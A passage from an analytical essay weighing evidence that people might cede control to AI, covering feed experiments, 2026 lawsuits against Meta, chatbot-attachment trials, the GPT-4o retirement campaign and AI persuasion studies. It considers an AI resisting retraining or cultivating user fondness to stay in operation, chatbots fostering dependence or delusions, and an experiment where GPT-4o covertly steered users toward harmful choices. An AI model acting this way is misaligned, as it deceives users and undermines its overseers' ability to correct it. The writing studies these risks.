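The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists, whose posts the algorithm promoted. They then saw posts from those accounts even in the chronological feed. Other users who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. A user of X could take back the choice of ranking with one click, but this did not undo the effects of the earlier ranking.

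Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest before the experiment began. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that these users may also have differed in traits, such as a desire for control, that could change how people react to a feed. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Because the algorithm depends on what X's owner prefers, another platform or another year could give a different result.

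Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about each side. X's own ranking, as it stood in 2023, apparently did not shift those feelings, but deliberately changing a feed can. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but the experiment was short.

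So feeds can change opinions and, to a lesser extent, priorities. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, which is the closest these experiments come to showing a change in what people want. But none of them tested the more specific prediction of the argument about training, that a feed changes people in ways that make them react more, or more predictably, and benefits from those changes. Users on X engaged more while the ranking was on, but this may be because the posts were more engaging, and a person who has become slightly more conservative isn't obviously easier to keep on the app.

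### What the 2026 trials established

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar lawsuits against social media companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous, failed to warn users and caused Kaley substantial harm. The jury awarded her $3 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of it. *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the jury awarded another $3 million in punitive damages. Despite the word "guilty" in that headline, the case was civil, not criminal. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed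 in July.

The verdict concerns one person. The jury didn't have to decide whether feeds harm most young people, or how much of Kaley's distress came from the ranking rather than notifications or the posts themselves. Kaley complained that the apps made it almost impossible for her to stop, and the jury didn't find that Instagram had made her want to use it in a way she endorsed. The finding is about captured attention, which fits the experiments on self-control.

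A second set of rulings came from New Mexico, where a jury in March ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. That finding is about the company's statements, so it doesn't depend on how the feed affected people. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, ruling without a jury, found that the platforms were a public nuisance and compared their effects to a factory's pollution, according to Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. He also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, note that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new measures. Meta said it would appeal.

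The judge agreed that the algorithms were addictive but did not restrict them. According to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he cited the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He said the same reasons prevented him from restricting infinite scrolling or autoplay videos.

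The largest case ended without a verdict. Four states took Meta to trial in California on 18 August on behalf of a larger coalition, and on 26 August the company agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which still needed court approval when the parties announced them. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. These users could also choose a feed that didn't use their personal data to select posts. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish what its feeds do to people. A second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements, and *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs'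 lawyers expect the next test cases to begin in March.

### How little authority feeds have obtained

Most people let a feed decide which posts they see first. In the experiment on X, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, when they joined the study. They were delegating a small decision, and they could always switch to the other tab. There is no evidence in the experiments or trials that people let a feed choose their job or their doctor, and no electorate has considered giving a feed control of public spending.

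A feed can still affect such decisions indirectly, because people whose policy priorities have shifted may vote for different leaders. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2020 election in which people who deactivated their accounts reported slightly less net support for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Newspapers have influenced elections for two centuries, and nobody would say that voters had ceded control to them. The influence becomes more serious if one company's ranking reaches most of the electorate, but people still make the decision themselves and can make a different one next time.

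Social media therefore supports part of the argument that people could hand control to AI. It shows that a system with no desire for influence can take up more of people's time than they would like and can slightly change their opinions. But it provides no example of people coming to want a system to decide for them.

### Where the comparison stops

The company that runs a feed chooses its target. If managers decide to give a reply a weight of 1 instead of 13.5, the feed will rank by the new weights and do nothing to prevent the change. Milli and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by building a timeline from the tweets that users said they valued. It contained less anger and less hostility towards opponents, although it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. An advanced AI system with goals of its own would be more worrying than a feed, because it could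 have a reason to resist such a change or to persuade its developers that the change was unwise. If the system had only habits left by training, its developers could retrain it much as a platform changes its weights. The main obstacle in both cases would be that the present target makes money.

Social media users give a feed their time but still make their own decisions, so even very heavy use is poor evidence that people would let a machine govern. An hour with an AI adviser is more worrying than an hour with a feed, because a minister who spends it accepting recommendations is practising accepting them. However, advice can turn out to be wrong in a way that scrolling can't, and a family that follows bad advice about a mortgage will eventually find out. That protects people less in matters like the national budget, where mistakes are slow to show.

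A feed can also only choose among posts that other people have written. In the X experiment, the ranking raised the conservative share of political posts only from about 31% to 34%. It could show someone a persuasive post, but it couldn't write a better one if she was unconvinced. A chatbot writes its reply for one person and can answer the objection she has just raised. Her conversation is also private, whereas thousands of people may see the same post, and some will complain about it. Advanced AI is clearly more worrying in this respect, though how much more depends on how persuasive its replies are.

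The difference may help the courts, however. Section 230 protects companies from liability for content that others provide, but it is much less clear that it covers what a company's own model writes. There is a hint of this in Biedscheid's ruling. He held that he couldn't order changes to Meta's ranking algorithm, but he ordered the company to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual exchanges with children. The order is narrow and concerns an extreme case, so it doesn't show that a court could forbid a chatbot from encouraging adults to defer to it.

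Finally, people have objected to social media even after long exposure to it. Kaley had used these products since early childhood and still took the companies to court. The News International's *'Addictive by design'* mentions that Australia has restricted children's use of social media and that Britain has been trying out a ban for under-16s. These objections are the best evidence from social media against the idea that people would drift contentedly into dependence, and to that extent they make advanced AI less worrying than the argument suggests.

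The resistance was slow and partial, though. The states filed their suit in 2023, nearly two decades after Facebook opened to the public, and the settlement's limits protect only minors. Competition also gave each company a reason not to be the first to make its product less compelling. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) quotes Meta's chief legal officer as saying that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". The default time limit for teenagers would fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar terms. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Meta would pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopted matching restrictions and made payments of their own. Companies that compete to sell AI advice would have the same reason not to act first.

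The pushback also depended on conditions that a successful AI adviser might remove. The plaintiffs were unhappy and could point to depression, lost sleep and time they regretted spending. Nobody has sued X for making him more conservative, and someone whom a feed had truly converted wouldn't feel injured. The voters in the referendum country are pleased with their budgets, so they would have no grievance either. The judges and legislators who acted against Meta didn't rely on Instagram for advice on how to rule or legislate. But officials who had taken an AI system's advice for fifteen years might well ask that same system whether the complaints against it had merit.

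## Attachment to chatbots and reliance on them

Many people grow fond of chatbots, which rarely happens with content feeds. This attachment could make a handover of control more likely in two ways. Users may object when somebody tries to switch the system off, and they may let it make more of their decisions. There is good evidence for the first effect, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

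### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he enjoys less every year. Wanting matters more to the argument about control, because people who want a system might keep using and defending it long after they stop enjoying it.

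Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot could separate the two. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust in steps. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model. Such a model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. At one layer, the researchers added a fixed list, v, which they had trained to make the model seek a relationship with the user:

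h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own list of numbers, h′ is the altered list, and λ is the dose. At a dose of +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. At −1, it was distant and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The trial also used doses of +0.5 and −0.5. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them.

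The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within them.

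### A month with a warm chatbot

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have disappeared after about 31 sessions in total, or a little over six weeks. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

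The measures of wanting and attachment were higher with the warm versions, and so were several beliefs about AI:

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions' lead over cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
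| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness in the first row separation distress. It grew by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones, while participants felt less and less understood. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Over the month, 23% of them came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers would expect one more person to follow that pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters.

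Questionnaires can exaggerate feelings, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. Some 44% said goodbye, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. But the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. This supports the idea that people become attached to a chatbot they use every day, but gives less support to the idea that warmth causes the attachment.

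A moderate dose of +0.5 had the strongest effect on engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same behaviour and found that models were getting warmer. The median model of 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, approaching the level with the strongest effect. Developers may not have intended this. If they train on ratings from single conversations, they measure the warm version's appeal when it is strongest.

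Talking to a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable benefit for psychosocial health. The warm and cold groups ended with the same emotional health, on a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression, and almost the same social health. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but that effect faded. Those who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy group had improved while the personal group stayed the same. If so, the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better.

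After one session, the warm versions had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI really was conscious, but after a month of repeated contact they had raised that belief by about five points. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

For the argument about ceding control, the trial is better evidence than anything from social media that a system's manner can change what people want. People were randomly assigned to a version, so the warmth must have caused the difference in their intentions. But the difference was only about six points in a hundred, and it concerned turning to the system for company rather than letting it make decisions.

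The subject of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. Part of this gap probably comes from the questions, which asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice. A conversation about someone's marriage is more likely to produce advice she can act on than a debate about pension policy. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. Wiping a chatbot's memory might therefore do very little to keep people from growing attached.

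The researchers also paid participants £12 an hour to talk to the chatbot, so the trial can't show how much time people would have spent talking to it without pay, or whether they would have started asking it what to do.

### How often people hand over their judgement

Researchers have to look at ordinary conversations to find out how often people defer to a chatbot of their own accord. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Software graded the conversations so that nobody had to read them. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

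The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead there. They graded each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe grade:

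| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 conversation in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. At the rate found for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. These rates are per conversation and don't show what share of people are affected, since one very dependent user could account for dozens of cases.

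Users mostly asked for the guidance they got, such as what they should do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write to a boyfriend, and they usually accepted it. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and signs of distorted action in about 1 in 5,600. They found no case of actually distorted values in this sample, but they were unlikely to find one because they were looking for regret, which a person whose values had changed might not feel.

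The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average, for beliefs, values and actions alike. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving good ratings. A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore learn of some of the harm, but not of harm that users hadn't recognised.

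The researchers also tested whether training rewards this conduct, using one of Anthropic's reward models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest, so this particular reward model pushed Claude neither towards taking over people's judgement nor away from it.

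Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential increased, most sharply from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so personal conversations may make up a larger part of the rated sample. A shift between topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

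The study covers only one company's product, and because it examines each conversation separately, it can't track how a person's dependence grows over months. The grading is also too coarse to give exact figures for rare events. The software was within one grade of a human judge more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one grade apart. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in 245. If the software had wrongly marked 5% of those conversations as severe, these errors would make up about a quarter of all the conversations marked severe.

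The paper's definition of disempowerment also differs from ceding control. It doesn't count deference alone as disempowerment, so a user who handed every decision to Claude and got results that fit her values wouldn't qualify, even if she had ceded control because she could no longer take the decisions back. The closest measure is severe reliance, in which users seemed unable to function without the AI. It appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. The transcripts show what users said about themselves, but someone who writes that she can't get through the day without Claude might manage perfectly well if it went offline.

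### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model many people relied on, from ChatGPT for most users without warning. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored the model for paying subscribers and said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it.

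The dispute continued in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. The company treated this as a safety measure, but campaigners demanded that it stop passing off other models as the one they had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use it in custom chatbots until 3 April.

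OpenAI justified the removal by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if the percentage referred to all of them, about 800,000 people a day were choosing the model. Campaigners objected that free users couldn't select it and that the system kept switching other people to GPT-5. If only one user in twenty had access to GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is still a small minority.

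The campaign was still going in October 2026, although its demands had shrunk. IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, counts 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. In February, about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive. OpenAI hadn't responded to these requests, and it was due to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o from its developer service on 23 October.

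The reversal in August shows that users' attachment can protect an AI system that does nothing to protect itself. Thousands of people pleaded for GPT-4o. An AI system that wanted to stay in operation would therefore have a reason to make people fond of it. But OpenAI still controlled the model. It chose to satisfy paying customers at a modest cost, and it kept the right to reverse that decision.

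OpenAI used that right in February, and people who had depended on GPT-4o for well over a year could not prevent its removal. This is good evidence that strong attachment in a small minority doesn't take control away from a company. The result might have been different if a third of users had objected, or if the minority had included the officials who regulate OpenAI. Users had very little control at any stage. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't take the model elsewhere.

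OpenAI also made the removal easier by giving its newer models some of what people missed. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, and that users could now adjust how warm ChatGPT was. This helped end people's dependence on GPT-4o by offering them a similar relationship with its successors. If GPT-4o had given people a taste for warmth, that taste was influencing how OpenAI built later models even after GPT-4o was gone.

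### Why users wanted it back

People might have fought to keep GPT-4o because they were attached to it or used it for work, or because they resented a company taking away something they had paid for. Only attachment would suggest that the chatbot had led people to want more from it than usefulness.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as friendship or grief, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and about 6% expressed both. One user had named his chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Others said they had spent months learning to use the model as a creative partner and that its replacement was less imaginative.

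Attachment was about twice as common as lost work routines in these posts, but the posts came from only 381 accounts. People who use a campaign's hashtag aren't typical customers, and someone who has merely lost a useful tool has less reason to post. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' ten categories.

Loss of choice seems to have affected the form of the protest. Of the posts that mentioned it, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 52%. Expressions of grief weren't significantly more common in any of these groups. Lai interprets this as a sign that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective demand for rights. The pattern fits that explanation, but saying that a company forced something on you is already close to claiming a right,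 so some connection was almost inevitable.

Wu's much larger collection, of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, contains all three motives: people valued the relationship, doubted that the replacement was adequate, and thought the decision unreasonable. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to classify the posts.

OpenAI gave notice in January, unlike in August, and offered replacements with adjustable warmth, yet the protests grew. This suggests that people were not mainly upset by the lack of warning. Versions of GPT-4o also stayed available to developers, so people who needed it for work could still reach it with some technical effort. BlueBeba was using it for live video in October while asking OpenAI to release the weights. Wanting to preserve a model permanently, even if nobody offers it as a service, looks much more like attachment than frustration at a disrupted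 work routine.

However, those still campaigning in October were probably the most attached of the original protesters, so their motives are weak evidence of everyone else's. In August 2025, work routines and consumer anger may well have mattered as much as affection. A newer petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), objects to OpenAI's plan to retire older voice features and emphasises customer choice, professional use and accessibility. People will evidently resist losing a familiar product even when they don't describe it as a friend.

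It's also uncertain how much GPT-4o's training contributed. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that its warm manner would have strengthened people's attachment. But about 16% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot in that trial felt worse about it afterwards. People may become somewhat attached to any system they talk to every day.

### Personas that users help to spread

Adele Lopez, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, reported in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) that from about April 2025, some people, mostly users of GPT-4o, came to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a distinct character. Many of these characters wrote in a mystical style and often brought up spirals. Whereas the #keep4o campaigners defended a model that already had millions of users, these users posted material on behalf of their own characters, including manifestos, appeals for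 AI rights, and prompts that others could paste into a chatbot to call up a similar character. Lopez calls these prompts "seeds", and texts meant to carry a character from one conversation to the next "spores".

The comparison with a parasite doesn't require the characters to want anything. Chain letters spread because they tell people to copy them, and letters without that instruction died out. If some chatbot characters happen to lead users to post seeds, those characters will appear in more conversations than characters that don't. This is an unusually clear example of the weak reading of the question, because users select the characters by copying them, without any developer or rating involved.

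*Who's in Charge?* provides some independent support for Lopez's observations. It describes users of Claude who wrote "memory files" to preserve a romantic partner's identity between sessions, and others whom Claude had encouraged to believe they were prophets or chosen ones. These cases involved another company's model, so the behaviour isn't limited to GPT-4o.

Lopez's explanation of that behaviour is less certain. She found her cases by searching public posts for them, so they can't show how common the phenomenon is. She also had no comparison group, so they can't show that the chatbot changed these users. Some might have joined another spiritual movement instead, and some were probably enjoying a shared piece of fiction. Users also wrote or edited much of the material, so it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading.

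Researchers could test the claim about spreading by starting some conversations with a seed and others with an equally mystical text that didn't ask anyone to pass it on, then counting how often people chose to share the result. If people consistently shared the seeded conversations more often, that would lend some support to the parasite comparison. The withdrawal of GPT-4o offers another test. Characters that depended on that model should have become rare after February 2026, while characters that spread through text alone should have survived in other chatbots.

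Even if Lopez is entirely right, the people she describes spent time on a character and spoke on its behalf, and some changed their beliefs about AI. They had no authority over anyone else to hand over to it.

### Rules for companion services

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots that people use for company. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires providers of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Providers must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. It also requires a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every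 three hours to take a break.

These rules would not have affected the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. Their participants knew they were talking to an AI and never talked for more than about ten minutes at a time, so a reminder after three hours would never have appeared. An earlier version of the California bill addressed the problem more directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

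China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 included reminders, such as one to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. Providers would have to assess users' dependence and step in when someone showed signs of addiction, and they couldn't obstruct a user who wanted to leave an emotional companion. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion.

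A ban on designing chatbots for dependence is hard to enforce because training can produce dependence unintentionally. The duty to measure dependence is more promising, since a regulator could compare the figures from year to year. But it requires companies to monitor users' emotions closely, and a company that knows exactly what makes users dependent could use that knowledge to increase their dependence.

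The rules had an effect before they came into force. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of China's largest technology companies would withdraw such agents. Their users were about to lose companions much as GPT-4o's users had, but because of a government's decision. The Chinese draft gave users no right to keep a companion. It required only that a provider closing a service handle the closure properly, for example by announcing it in advance.

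## How far AI can persuade people

Attachment can make people want a chatbot's company, but they have to decide to give it authority, and a system that aimed at that decision would probably have to persuade them. Persuasion can change a person's beliefs, desires, individual actions, or disposition to defer. A finance minister might come to believe that a road levy would raise more than a fuel tax. He might come to want quiet administration rather than a say in it. He might sign this year's budget without amendments when he otherwise wouldn't have. Or he might become disposed to defer, so that he also signs next year's budget, whatever is in it.

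The argument's fourth premise, that people would cede control, depends mainly on how willing they are to defer to AI. Voting in a referendum is a single act, but few voters would make a machine's authority permanent because of one conversation unless they were already used to letting it decide. Most experiments measure either a belief just after a conversation or one small act. They can show how much a system influences people in fifteen minutes, but not whether those people would let it choose for them afterwards.

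### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The strongest test so far compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

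The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited talented amateurs by holding a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and inviting roughly the top tenth.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
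| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

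The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These results are hard to dismiss as a victory over weak opponents, but they come from typed conversations between strangers, which suit a chatbot better than a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a persuader the audience already knows and trusts might do better. If so, both a minister's old friend and an AI adviser with a good fifteen-year record would have an advantage.

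### What makes a system persuasive

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more such claims changed more minds. The limit also made the AI's replies shorter and slower, so this comparison alone can't establish that the drop in claims made it less persuasive. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

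A larger set of experiments had already pointed to facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model, and varied the models, their training and their instructions. They could then estimate how much each change added:

| Change to the system | Extra shift, in points out of 100 |
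|---|---|
| Instructing it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing its most persuasive replies, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| Choosing its most persuasive replies, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

The second and third rows describe a technique similar to the one developers use for ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system wrote at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. Anyone with modest resources and enough recorded conversations could therefore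 build a capable persuader.

A developer could also change a system's persuasiveness unintentionally. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently by OpenAI after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

None of the personalisation methods the researchers tried added more than one point, which goes against the common fear that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. But they gave the models only a few demographic and political details, the person's opinion and the reasons for it. An AI adviser that had worked with a minister for years would also know which arguments had persuaded him before, and these experiments don't measure how much that would add.

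Instructing the systems to emphasise information made them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly participants felt that it had lied.

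An AI budget adviser is well placed to persuade in this way, because a ministry expects it to write long reports full of figures. Unlike participants in an online chat, the minister could have his staff check them. How much that protects him depends on whether he still employs people who can check such reports.

### From belief to action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that an AI's effect on what people think can differ from its effect on what they do. A system that convinced people it would govern well might therefore not win their votes. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, which required entering their name and email address on a separate page. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points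 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation. The combinations that increased support for a petition most were no better than the rest at getting people to sign it. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

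A system that wanted a yes vote might therefore gain more by getting existing supporters to vote than by changing anyone's mind. The 13-point shifts in opinion are also a poor guide to how many people would act. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and supporters who sign one are doing something they already approved of.

### Hidden aims

An AI adviser that steers people towards its own ends would be working against them while appearing to help. Two groups of researchers have tested whether people resist this. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Participants imagined a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend, and rated four options before and after at least ten exchanges with the chatbot. One option was best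 and the others were harmful, like a cheap tracker with a subscription that would take the buyer over budget. The neutral version was told to help the user, the second was told to secretly promote one of the harmful options, and the third was given the same secret goal and a list of psychological tactics.

On emotional decisions, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the second version, compared with 13% with the neutral one. On financial decisions, about 62% shifted with the second version. The paper gives two figures for the neutral version, 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference. Most participants called the manipulative versions helpful, although on financial decisions, 13% of those who got the second version and 29% of those who got the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

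The experiment was small, and because the products were imaginary, participants had nothing to lose and could not look up information elsewhere. It is better evidence of how people treat an assistant they have no reason to suspect than of what they would do with their own savings.

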